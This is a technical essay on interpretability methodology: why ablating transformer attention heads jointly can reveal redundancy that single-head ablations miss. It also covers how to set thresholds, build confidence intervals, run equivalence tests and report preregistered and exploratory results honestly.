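*The Communication Map* includes joint ablations for a different copying task in the same model. Each prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block repeated exactly. Copying is measured by how much lower the model's loss is on the second block than on the first. Wang, the paper's author, replaced heads' outputs with their means, also before the output matrix. The heads come from a group of 30 that Wang identified from the model's weights alone.

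| Heads ablated together | Share of the gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating five random heads from the same layers as the induction heads typically removed only 0.5% of the gain. So this kind of copying clearly depends on a group of five heads, but none of them is in Huang's top five.

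The difference in tasks could explain this, or induction heads may substitute for each other, so that each ranks low when ablated alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) has some evidence for the second explanation. It zeroed only the strongest induction head in each of several small models and found a weak or non-significant effect on copying in the GPT-2 family. It also used a different copying score and type of ablation, so its results are only roughly comparable with the 60.8% figure.

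Head 4.11 is an even better example of what single-head effects can miss. Ablating it alone destroys 1.9% of the gain, but ablating it after the other 24 heads destroys a further 59.4%, an interaction of +57.5 points. Some of the 24 can probably replace it in passing information about the previous token to the induction heads.

The interaction between these 25 heads and the five induction heads has the opposite sign. Ablated separately, the two groups have effects that add up to 133.7%, but ablating all 30 heads together destroys 94.7%, an interaction of −39.0 points. We would expect this if the early heads supply information that the induction heads use. Comparing the total for all 30 heads with its three parts gives an interaction of +18.5 points, which is the sum of a large positive interaction and this large negative one. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the whole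 group was mildly redundant.

### Are the five heads specific to copying?

A head can matter for copying because it does something that nearly every task needs. To test for this, Huang compared the heads' average effect on copying with their average effect on arithmetic. The difference on held-out data was 0.139 nats, which would put the effect on arithmetic at about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying.

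Huang compared this difference with the same measure for random heads and got a p-value of 0.078, meaning that about 77 of the 1,000 random draws produced a difference in favour of copying at least as large as the chosen heads did.

The test already somewhat favoured the chosen heads over the random draws, because Huang selected them for large effects on copying, with no requirement on arithmetic. Among heads that do general processing, this selection would tend to pick those that happen to matter more for copying, so we would expect a positive difference even if none of the chosen heads was dedicated to copying.

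Huang then repeated the whole procedure once with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The effect on copying persisted, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats. The p-value rose to 0.274, as about 273 of the 1,000 random draws now produced a difference at least as large.

The drop in the difference from 0.139 to 0.056 is more informative than the rise in the p-value. The p-value depends on how precisely each head's effect is estimated and on how much the heads really differ, and more examples improve only the precision. Even a true difference of 0.139 might therefore have stayed unremarkable among random draws, however many examples were used. If the difference had stayed at 0.139, one could still have argued that the heads modestly favour copying, but at 0.056 there is little effect left to explain.

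Huang reports both runs and concludes that the evidence for task specificity "is not robust on GPT-2". A researcher who had stopped after the first run could have called its p-value of 0.078 "marginally significant" and kept the claim. Huang's wording is if anything a little generous, since neither p-value was below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the results also don't establish that the heads matter equally for both tasks, which would require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any meaningful difference.

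### The test passes in DistilGPT2

Huang repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, which got 90% of the copying examples right. The five chosen heads were 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2 and 5.0. All figures in the table are in nats and were measured on held-out data.

| Measure | Chosen heads | Random heads: mean (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on copying | 0.586 | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
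| Effect on copying, layer-matched controls | 0.586 | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Copying minus arithmetic | 0.492 | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

Here the difference between the tasks was far outside the range for random heads (p = 0.001). Unlike the p-value for copying alone, this one was not almost guaranteed to be low, because Huang hadn't selected the heads for their effect on arithmetic.

Huang treats this as a second test of the procedure and does not claim that the two models contain the same circuit. That seems right, since the DistilGPT2 result doesn't make up for the larger and more reliable run on GPT-2 small, which went against the claim about that model. Huang also didn't repeat the DistilGPT2 test with 500 examples, though a difference of 0.492 would have to shrink much more than one of 0.139 to disappear.

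Both tests share the weakness of the arithmetic task. If a model can't do arithmetic at all, a small effect on its score could mean that the heads are specific to copying, or only that there was no ability to damage. A comparison task that the model can do would be more informative. *The Communication Map* measured the loss on ordinary text as well as on repeated tokens. Ablating its five induction heads raised the loss from 0.21 to 7.65 nats on the repeated block, but by only 0.09 nats on ordinary text. GPT-2 small predicts ordinary text reasonably well, so the ablation could have damaged that ability. The small increase is therefore decent evidence that those heads matter much more for copying than for prediction in general.

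## A preregistered study that skipped most joint ablations

Huang committed to reporting the larger run whatever it showed. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, went further and preregistered their main predictions, writing them down before seeing the data that would test them. But those predictions did not cover their claims about attention heads, and they skipped the joint ablation of selected heads in three of their five models.

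The study examined sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a plus instead of a minus or the reverse. In one task, Qwen-2.5-72B computes a determinant, a number found by adding and subtracting products of the entries in a grid. In one example, it gets every product right but writes a minus where a plus belongs, so it answers 323 instead of 83. The other task is integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a new minus sign each time the model uses it.

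Agarwal and colleagues replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and measured the "sign lead", the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. When the written sign is wrong, ablating the cause of the mistake should lower the lead, and the sign flips if the lead drops below zero. In all five models, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Direct contributions to the logits came mainly from late MLPs.

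### Criteria frozen before the test

Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 discovery cases to choose layers and criteria, and kept 2,253 new cases for the test. Before computing any held-out result for a model, they committed its predictions, pass criteria, target layers and held-out files to version control. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed. That count includes one test on Llama that they added later and label exploratory. They also report the six failures: four near-misses in Gemma, one in Mistral and one clear miss in Qwen.

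Four of the criteria concern ablating MLP layers, all on determinant errors. A case "beats" the random sets if ablating the chosen layers lowers its lead more than ablating about 95% of 40 random five-layer sets does.

| Ablation | Criterion | Held-out result | Random sets: mean (range) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, joint | mean change −1.5 or lower; at least 30% of cases beat random sets | −1.24; 26.2% | +0.49 (−0.36 to +1.31) | near-miss |
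| Mistral, joint | −0.30 or lower; −1.5 or lower where the lead starts at 2 or more; at least 20% beat random sets | −0.32; −2.73; 31.0% | −0.23 (−0.57 to +0.16) | pass |
| Phi, joint | −1.0 or higher (a predicted null); under 50% beat random sets | −0.19; 4.7% | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) | pass |
| Phi, layers 37 and 39 singly | both lower than two control layers | −0.21 and −0.17, against +0.12 and −0.10 | – | pass |

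Llama and Qwen both met the corresponding criteria, which required the lead to fall when the experimenters subtracted a "sign direction" (the direction in the residual stream that separates minus from plus) from single layers.

Gemma failed its joint criterion and Mistral passed, but the comparison with random layers favours Gemma. Gemma's average change is well outside the range for random sets, while Mistral's is within it. The better evidence for Mistral comes from individual cases, 31% of which beat their random sets, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

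Agarwal and colleagues attribute Gemma's near-misses to frozen layers that turned out not to be the best. For the joint ablation, the mix of cases is probably a better explanation. In the discovery data, 73% of Gemma's determinant errors had a lead of at least 2 logits, compared with 39% in the held-out data. The 49 held-out cases with such a lead lost 3.15 logits on average, which accounts for nearly all of the effect. With the discovery mix, the average loss would have been about 2.3 logits, enough to meet the first half of the criterion.

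The paper describes the layer ablation inconsistently. In one appendix, it replaces the MLPs' outputs with their means, and in another it removes only the part along the sign direction. The results fit mean replacement better, because removing only that part from Llama's layer 79 lowered the lead by 0.86 logits, while the reported effect of ablating the layer is 1.79.

### Heads ablated one at a time

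None of the 29 scored predictions concerns an attention head, and the paper describes some of its head ablations as an exploratory add-on. Preregistration therefore doesn't make the conclusion that "attention is not the carrier" of the sign any more credible.

For each model, Agarwal and colleagues ranked late heads by their direct contribution to the sign lead and ablated a few of them one at a time. These included heads that ranked as supporting the written sign ("pushers"), heads that ranked as opposing it ("correctors") and some from the middle of the ranking. None of these ablations flipped a sign, and the table gives the largest drop in the lead on error cases.

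| Model | Heads tested | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | −0.03 | not run |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Phi-4-14B | 8 | −0.46 (discovery) | −0.23 (discovery) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 12 | −0.17 | −0.12 (discovery) |

These are small samples. Qwen has 64 heads in each of 80 layers, so the 12 tested heads are about 0.2% of the total. The ranking also came from the intact model, where a dormant backup head contributes little, so it would not be selected.

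In Phi, head 33 in layer 36 directly contributes 2.89 logits to the lead on determinants, more than any MLP layer does. Ablating it lowered the lead by 0.46 in one run and raised it by 0.01 in another. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direct contribution overstates the head's importance. But if they zeroed the head, something must have made up for nearly 2.9 logits, just as other components in GPT-2 small made up for most of the 2.52 logits lost by ablating the name movers. Final normalisation alone could do this only if removing one head shrank the residual stream by about a sixth.

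According to the appendix with the results, the experiment zeroed Phi's heads, but according to the pipeline description, it replaced their outputs with means. If it used means, there is a simple explanation. A head that adds the same 2.89 logits on every case would keep adding them after mean ablation, so nothing would need to compensate. The code is public, so it should be possible to check which method the experiment used.

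### Joint ablations in Gemma and Mistral

Agarwal and colleagues ablated heads jointly in Gemma, where single heads had shown some effect on integration by parts, and in Mistral on determinants as a comparison. Each table cell gives the average change in the lead, with the number of flips in brackets.

| Model, task and data | Cases | Pushers | Correctors | Pushers and a corrector | Mid-ranked heads |
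|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants, discovery | 92 | −0.64 (1) | +0.75 (1) | −0.24 (2) | 0.00 (0) |
| Gemma, determinants, held-out | 126 | −0.16 (3) | +0.20 (2) | −0.03 (2) | +0.01 (0) |
| Gemma, integration, discovery | 70 | −1.64 (3) | +1.85 (1) | −0.54 (3) | −0.01 (0) |
| Gemma, integration, held-out | 73 | −0.80 (5) | +0.83 (2) | −0.41 (4) | −0.02 (0) |
| Mistral, determinants, discovery | 93 | −0.29 (1) | +0.11 (0) | −0.22 (0) | +0.01 (1) |

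On Gemma's held-out integration problems, ablating the pushers together flipped five signs that ablating any single head had not. Adding a corrector to the group roughly halved the change in the lead, because the two kinds of head have opposite effects. Ablating a mixed group can therefore have little effect even when the individual heads matter.

The only control for these ablations is one group of mid-ranked heads per row. The 40 random sets were used in the MLP experiments. A few dozen random groups of late heads would be a better comparison, especially in Gemma, where the heads were ranked by direct contributions that were all close to zero.

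On held-out integration problems, Gemma lost 0.80 logits without the pushers and 0.91 without the five MLP layers, so ablating a few heads did nearly as much as ablating five whole layers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Gemma's heads still matter less than its MLPs, but they compare the 0.80, which covers all cases, with an MLP figure of 1.73 that covers only cases with an initial lead of at least 2.

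### Why flat single-head results don't settle the question

Agarwal and colleagues skipped the joint ablation for Phi, Llama and Qwen because the single-head effects were flat. They write that, with nothing to add up, "the joint-head question answers itself". This assumes that the joint effect is close to the sum of the single-head effects, which is what a joint ablation is supposed to test.

Ablating heads one at a time would show little effect if backup heads compensated for each missing head. It could also show little effect without any backup, if many heads each contributed a small amount. For example, a hundred heads contributing 0.05 logits each would together supply 5 logits, nearly all of Qwen's average lead of 5.19 on the held-out determinant errors, but ablating any one of them would barely change that lead.

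The study's own MLP results are a counterexample. On Qwen's determinants, ablating the strongest layer alone lowered the lead by 0.46 logits and ablating the next strongest lowered it by 0.42, so the five layers' separate effects add up to at most 2.14. Ablating all five together lowered the lead by 2.52. Agarwal and colleagues call small single-layer effects with a large joint effect the signature of redundant writing. If they had treated the layers as they treated the heads, they might never have run the joint ablation that revealed this redundancy.

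The conclusion could also extend only so far, because an MLP works on one position at a time. Any information about the earlier steps that the model has when it writes the sign must have reached that position through attention. Ablating enough heads at that position would almost certainly change the result, but it is unclear whether ablating a small group of late heads would be enough.

The list of skipped experiments also includes results on integration by parts, which went from +0.29 in discovery to −0.34 on held-out data for Mistral, and from +1.61 to −0.04 for Phi. All four figures come from joint ablations of MLP layers, so they don't help answer the question about heads.

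Some of the study's other results do come from joint ablations. Zeroing all the attention in Qwen's layer 77 flipped none of 147 held-out determinant errors, while ablating the five MLP layers flipped 24 of the same cases. This is decent evidence that the sign doesn't depend on that layer's heads alone. It doesn't rule out backups in the other 79 layers, and the paper reports only the flips, not how much the lead changed.

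For Phi, ablating the MLPs and attention in layers 36 to 39 together flipped two of 58 determinant errors. This is weak evidence about heads or MLPs, because Phi's median lead on these errors was 17.8 logits, so even a very large effect could leave every sign unchanged.

Another experiment suggests that Phi's heads matter together. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the sign direction from two MLP layers and also zeroed some of the attention, which lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by 6.70 logits. Subtracting three times as much from the same layers, while leaving the attention intact, lowered it by 8.04. If the effect is proportional to the amount subtracted, the MLP part of the combined ablation accounts for about 2.7 logits. The other 4 would come from the attention or its interaction with the MLPs. This estimate is rough, since larger subtractions may have less effect per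 unit, but it is hard to reconcile with Phi's heads doing nothing.

Testing 12 heads one at a time on Qwen's 147 held-out determinant errors took 1,764 ablated runs. A direct test, ablating the pushers together, would have taken only 147 more.

### A joint null in a model of cells

A null result from the joint ablations would also have needed interpreting. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports such a result in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Geneformer's tokens are genes, and some researchers read strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

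Kendiukhov tested whether a model's attention could predict which genes change activity when biologists suppress another gene. He measured this as the chance that a gene whose activity changes gets a higher attention weight than one whose activity doesn't. This score averaged 0.704 over 280 suppressed genes, where guessing would give 0.5. He then ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, and zeroed the top heads in groups.

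| Heads ablated together | Drop in score, "regulatory" heads | Drop in score, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing regulatory heads never caused a statistically significant drop, but removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones and that the signal is spread redundantly across the network. The random results are too erratic to show that the regulatory heads matter less. Removing 50 random heads did almost nothing, so the drop at 20 may come from one or two influential heads in that group.

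Some of the ablations may also have been unable to affect the score. Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed it by exactly 0.0000, and so did zeroing the MLP in layer 15 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Compensation by other components would rarely be that exact. The baseline score of 0.704 is also the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments read the score from that layer, nothing after its attention step could affect it. Zeroing the MLP in layer 8, which comes before that step, lowered the score by 0.0053.

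Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect on the model. Disrupting the regulatory heads changed its output about 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. He takes this as evidence of real redundancy. It shows that the interventions worked, but if the score comes from attention in layer 13, the final output can change without the score changing.

### No role, a backup elsewhere or an insensitive measure

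If ablating several heads together doesn't change the score, the heads may have no role in the behaviour, components outside the group may be able to replace them, or the measure may be unable to register their effect. It is easiest to check the measure first, which requires a positive control, an ablation that ought to change the score and does. Kendiukhov acknowledges that his study has no decisive positive control, though he argues that other comparisons show the score can vary. For Geneformer, a simple start would be to ablate only heads in layers before the one that supplies the score.

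Phi's MLP layers pass this check on the sign lead. Ablating the five chosen layers lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by only 0.19 logits, but ablating random sets of five lowered it by 2.70 on average, so the lead can move. The layers don't pass on the flip count, because the combined ablation flipped no signs even though it lowered the lead by 6.70 logits.

If the measure works, the next step is to look outside the group for components that take over when it is ablated, as Wang and colleagues did after ablating the name movers. If ablating the group along with these replacements does more damage than ablating the replacements alone, the group had a role that did not show up when only the group was ablated. Finding no replacements makes it more likely that the group has no role, but the search can cover only a small share of the possible combinations.

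A later study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced Geneformer's sparse-autoencoder features, ablated components in combination, and reported redundancy in the model. Redundancy could reasonably explain why ablating the regulatory heads had small effects, but it can't explain the exact zeros if the score was fixed before the ablated layers ran.

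## Setting a threshold and reporting a mean effect that falls short

Agarwal and colleagues fixed cutoffs in advance, which let them report that 23 of 29 predictions passed. For the joint ablation in Gemma, one cutoff was an average drop of 1.5 logits, but the measured drop was 1.24. To interpret a near-miss like this, a reader needs to know what passing would have meant and how precisely the study measured the effect.

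### What passing each kind of threshold means

Researchers use at least five kinds of threshold to decide whether an ablation disrupted a behaviour. Ablating a group of heads can meet any of these thresholds while the model still behaves much as before.

| Threshold | What passing means | How a group can pass without disrupting the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the baseline lost | The average score fell by a large share of its original value | The original margin was large, so the right answer still wins |
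| Flip rate | The top answer changed on many prompts | The original margins were tiny, or wrong answers became right |
| Multiple of the random-group effect | The chosen heads did several times as much damage as random heads | Random heads did almost nothing, so a tiny effect is a large multiple |
| z-score | The effect is far from the random average, relative to the spread of random effects | All the random groups had nearly the same effect |
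| p-value | Random groups would rarely do as much damage | The effect is small but stands out from very consistent random results |

If a model starts with a logit difference of 4 and loses half of it, the right answer is still about seven times as likely as the wrong one. The flip rate can also mislead, because it counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. At least 37% of Pythia's variable-binding answers changed when Xu ablated five heads, but accuracy rose.

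The multiple, the z-score and the p-value measure how unusual an effect is among random groups, not how large it is. Xu listed as a partial cause one OLMo group whose effect was 1.8 times the random effect. Xu also counted a cluster as passing with a z-score of 1.83 on a task where the model was 1% accurate.

A smaller p-value can accompany a smaller effect. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models eight labelled texts and asked them to label a ninth. They zeroed heads that seemed to help the model focus on the task, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. In Llama 3-8B, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.1%, with a p-value of 0.000003. In the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, on prompts where the right label did not appear among the examples, accuracy fell from 14.5% to 1.1%, with a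 p-value of 0.02. The second ablation removed almost all of the ability but has a higher p-value because the results of zeroing random heads varied about five times as much.

These p-values match those from a normal distribution fitted to the random results. Getting a p-value of 0.000003 by ranking the chosen heads against random groups would require more than 300,000 groups.

Without a threshold for effect size, almost any drop in performance can pass as confirmation. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) presents six-head ablations in a two-class classifier as causal validation because performance fell in every case. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and misses, fell by 0.007 to 0.015 from a baseline of about 0.91. Ablating one set of six heads, chosen for their role in correct negative answers, reduced correct positives by 138 and correct negatives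 by only nine.

A claim that a behaviour depends on particular heads therefore needs two thresholds, one for the size of the effect and one for the comparison with random heads. The second is needed because ablating random groups of heads from a critical layer can also do severe damage.

### Two ways to average a fraction

With Y as the average logit difference over the prompts, the fraction lost when a researcher ablates the group S is

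$$F = \frac{Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)}{Y(\varnothing)}$$

This formula treats a score of zero as the absence of the behaviour. That makes sense for a logit difference, where zero means that the model favours neither answer, but not for accuracy on a task with two possible answers, where guessing gets 50%. If an ablation cut accuracy from 90% to 50%, the model would be reduced to guessing, but the formula would give an effect of only 44%, which falls short of a 50% threshold.

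Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, avoid this problem by scoring circuits relative to the fully ablated model instead of zero. The same correction here would make the denominator Y(∅) − Y(all), where Y(all) is the score with every component ablated.

F is a ratio of means. A researcher could instead calculate the fraction lost on each prompt and average the results, which gives a mean of ratios:

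$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Y_i(\varnothing) - Y_i(S)}{Y_i(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two prompts have intact logit differences of 4 and 0.2, and ablation lowers each by 1. The ratio of means is 2/4.2, or 48%. The separate losses are 25% and 500%, so the mean of ratios is 262.5%. The ratio of means weights each prompt by its intact logit difference, while the mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, so a prompt with a tiny intact difference can dominate the result. A negative intact difference is worse because it reverses the sign of the loss. A fall from −0.5 to −1 gives a "loss" of −100%, which looks like an improvement.

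Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the two ways of averaging on the GPT-2 small name task. They kept the circuit's heads, ablated the rest and measured the percentage of the logit difference that remained. Averaging the percentages from each prompt gave substantially higher figures than the method Wang and colleagues had used, which calculated one percentage from the average logit differences. On a few prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

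The ratio of means is the safer default, but it can hide differences between prompts, so plotting the losses on individual prompts also helps. The preset rule should specify which formula is used.

### A 41% loss against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a researcher decides in advance that ablating five chosen heads will count as disrupting the behaviour if it removes at least 50% of the mean logit difference on held-out prompts and does more damage than at least 95% of matched random groups. The test uses 50 prompts, each with an intact logit difference of 4, so both ways of averaging give the same percentage loss. Ablating the five heads lowers the mean to 2.36, a loss of 41%. None of the 99 random groups from the same layers causes a loss of more than 12% when ablated.

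The result fails the rule because 41% is less than 50%. A confidence interval adds information about the mean loss on the wider population that these 50 prompts represent.

If the 95% interval for the mean loss is 33–49%, it excludes both zero and the 50% threshold. The heads clearly matter, but the true mean loss is probably below the threshold. More prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't change that conclusion.

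If the interval is 33–56%, the heads still clearly matter, but the true mean loss could be on either side of 50%, so the study neither demonstrates disruption nor rules it out. The interval extends further above 41% than below it. This can happen with a bootstrap, which redraws the prompts at random many times and recalculates the mean each time, because a few prompts with very large losses can stretch the upper end.

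A stricter rule, which statisticians call a minimum-effect test, would require the whole interval to lie above 50%. A mean loss of 55% with an interval of 47–63% would pass the original rule but fail this one. The 50.6% loss from ablating all eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small would pass the stricter rule only if its interval extended less than 0.6 percentage points below the estimate.

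Both intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts, not the uncertainty about what a different replacement value would have done. If the 50 prompts came from five templates, treating them as independent would probably make the intervals too narrow, and resampling whole templates would be better.

### Two kinds of prompt behind one average

A mean loss of 41% could come from 50 prompts that each lost about 41%. It could also come from 30 prompts that lost 65% and 20 that lost 5%:

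$$0.6 \times 65\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 41\%$$

The 95% interval for the second set is about 33–49%, so neither the mean nor the interval reveals the split.

The two cases support different conclusions. In the second, the heads matter a lot for most prompts and very little for the rest, and no prompt has a loss close to the average. Whether the group passes also depends on the mix of prompts. With 75% of the first kind instead of 60%, the mean loss would reach 50% without any change in the model. A change in the mix like this probably explains Gemma's near-miss.

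The flip rate doesn't show the split either. A prompt that loses 65% of a logit difference of 4 still has 1.4 left, so the right answer still has a higher logit than the wrong one on every prompt.

If the two kinds of prompt also have different intact logit differences, the choice of formula can determine whether the mean effect reaches the threshold. In each row below, the mean intact logit difference is 4.

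| Intact, prompts losing 65% | Intact, prompts losing 5% | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 7 | 41% | 23% |
| 6 | 1 | 41% | 59% |

A mean effect can hide large differences between datasets. When Cho and colleagues ablated their chosen heads in Qwen 2.5-3B, average accuracy over six datasets fell by 5.6 points. Accuracy fell by 21 points on one dataset of film reviews, from 91.8% to 70.6%, and rose on three of the others.

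Rai and colleagues found similar variation within single tasks. They made variants of a task, such as active and passive versions, and looked for a circuit on each one. The two circuits each worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93% of the behaviour on that item but only 27% on the eighth.

To check whether the prompts fall into two kinds, a researcher can split them by template, word order or another feature that does not depend on the result. Sorting them by how much the ablation weakened the behaviour produces a high group and a low group even if the differences are noise. A researcher who notices a pattern only after the test should check it on new prompts.

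### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose ablating another group of heads causes a mean loss of 4%, and the 95% interval includes zero. The researcher can't conclude that the heads have no effect, because a small or noisy experiment would give the same result even if the effect were moderate.

Equivalence testing can show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, before seeing the result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. If losses or gains of less than 10% are too small to matter, one test checks whether the data rule out a loss of 10% or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of 10% or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely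 between −10% and +10%. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows 5% in one tail.

If the 90% interval for the 4% loss runs from −4% to 12%, the result is inconclusive. With about four times as many prompts and the same mean, the interval would be about 0% to 8%, and the researcher could call the loss negligible by this standard.

An effect can also be both real and negligible. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale and differences below 0.5 don't matter. With 15 people per group, the data can rule out neither zero nor a difference larger than 0.5, but with 200 per group they rule out both.

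The smallest effect of interest should come from the claim under test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe a drug that halves the force of a muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. If halving the force takes a change of about 0.3 pH units, a change that stays within 0.1 units can't fully explain the loss. The threshold for an ablation should likewise depend on how large a loss the proposed explanation requires. If the claim is that five heads supply most of the signal for an answer, a loss of under 10% from ablating them would count strongly against it, unless backup heads compensated.

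For a replication, the textbook chapter suggests setting the threshold at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For 50 prompts whose losses have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a mean loss of about 6.5%.

A study needs a smallest effect of interest that is separate from its threshold for disruption. If it sets only the 50% threshold, it has no category for a real but partial effect, and readers may treat a 41% loss as zero.

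### Wording the result

If the threshold for disruption is 50% and the smallest effect of interest is 10%, the possible results need at least four different reports.

| Report | When to use it | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold met | The mean loss is at least 50% and exceeds the controls | "Ablating the five heads removed 58% of the logit difference, above our preset threshold of 50%." |
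| Threshold missed, with a real effect | The mean loss is below 50%, but clearly above zero and the controls | "Ablating the five heads removed 41% of the logit difference (95% interval 33–49%). This missed our preset threshold of 50% but exceeded the loss from all 99 matched random groups." |
| Inconclusive | The data rule out neither zero nor a loss of 10% | "The mean loss was 4% (90% interval −4% to 12%). We can't tell whether these heads have an effect large enough to matter." |
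| Negligible | The 90% interval lies within ±10% | "The mean loss was 4% (90% interval 0% to 8%), within the range of ±10% that we had defined as negligible." |

With the wider interval of 33–56%, the second report should also include the sentence "The data do not rule out a true mean loss of 50% or more." The result is then inconclusive about the threshold, but it still shows that the heads matter.

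If the loss is clearly above zero but ablating random groups of heads does just as much damage, the report should state that the experiment found no effect specific to the chosen heads.

Phrases such as "approached the threshold" or "partially disrupted" blur these distinctions unless the researcher defined them beforehand. Saying "the heads are not involved" blurs them too. Even a negligible joint effect wouldn't establish that claim, because heads outside the group may compensate for the ablated ones.

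### How many prompts it takes

The number of prompts needed depends mainly on how close the true mean loss is to the boundary. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success, it is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses across prompts and d is the distance from the true mean to the boundary. In the invented example with two kinds of prompt, σ is about 30 points.

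| True mean loss | What the researcher wants to show | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | The loss is below 50% | about 95 |
| 47% | The loss is below 50% | about 860 |
| 49% | The loss is below 50% | about 7,700 |
| 5% | The loss is below 10% | about 310 |
| 0% | The effect is within ±10% | about 100 |

The last row needs slightly more prompts than the formula gives, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With only 50 prompts and a true loss of 41%, the researcher would have about a two-thirds chance of showing that the loss is below 50%.

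If the true loss is exactly 50%, no number of prompts can reliably settle which side of the threshold it is on. Running extra prompts through a language model usually takes little compute, but thousands of variations on one template add less information than the formula assumes. Extra prompts also don't make up for having too few random groups.

### Changes made after seeing the result

A researcher who sees 41% can easily find an analysis that passes:

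- **Lowering the threshold.** The result passes at 40%. Any positive effect passes some threshold, so a threshold chosen afterwards can't fail.
- **Adding heads.** Larger groups tend to do more damage even when the heads are random. The 512 matched heads in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment removed 42% of the model's accuracy. The enlarged group would need new random groups of the same size and new prompts.
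- **Switching the measure.** The mean loss is 41%, but 60% of the prompts lost more than half of their logit difference. Reporting that "most prompts were disrupted" replaces the original claim with a different one.
- **Dropping prompts.** If the researcher removes ten of the 20 prompts that lost only 5%, the mean loss of the remaining 40 is exactly 50%.

Repeating the test and keeping the best result has a similar effect. If the true mean loss is 47%, one set of 50 prompts has about a 24% chance of reaching 50%, but the best of three sets has a 56% chance.

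*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) explains the problem in terms of severity. A claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. When a researcher can keep changing the analysis until something passes, a favourable result is likely even if the claim is false.

However, severity doesn't always require a hypothesis fixed in advance. In Mayo's example, investigators search a DNA database for a match to a criminal. The search produces the hypothesis, but the match is still strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. Analysing ablation data in many ways rarely meets this condition, because it is not unusual to find a moderately large effect somewhere in the results.

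Some late changes improve a test. A researcher who discovers that the code zeroed a slice of the layer's output instead of a head should fix the bug, even after seeing the result. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) recommends judging a change by its effect on both the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. Fixing the bug clearly improves validity, and the researcher has little freedom in how to do it. Dropping ten inconvenient prompts does not improve validity, and it leaves the researcher free to choose which prompts to drop.

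### Reporting exploratory analyses

A researcher can still run any of these analyses, as long as the paper reports the planned result first and labels the others as exploratory. Willroth and Atherton (2024) propose a standard table for changes to a preregistered plan. It lists the original wording, what changed, why, when, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation, with a separate part for decisions the original plan left open. They also recommend reporting the planned analysis alongside the revised one.

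The timing matters because a choice made after seeing the result is more open to bias. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends that researchers report when they made major changes. A recent trial, *Effects of Adding a Structured Exercise Programme to Ergonomics Training*, is a good model because it states plainly that the choice of a single primary outcome "was made after data collection and is post hoc".

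A suitable report of the invented experiment would be: "The preset analysis gave a mean loss of 41%, below the threshold of 50%. After seeing this result, we examined individual prompts and found a loss of about 65% on 30 of the 50. This second analysis was exploratory, and we have not tested the pattern on new prompts." In the next study, the researcher could preset a 50% threshold for prompts of that kind only, as long as they can identify those prompts before ablating anything.

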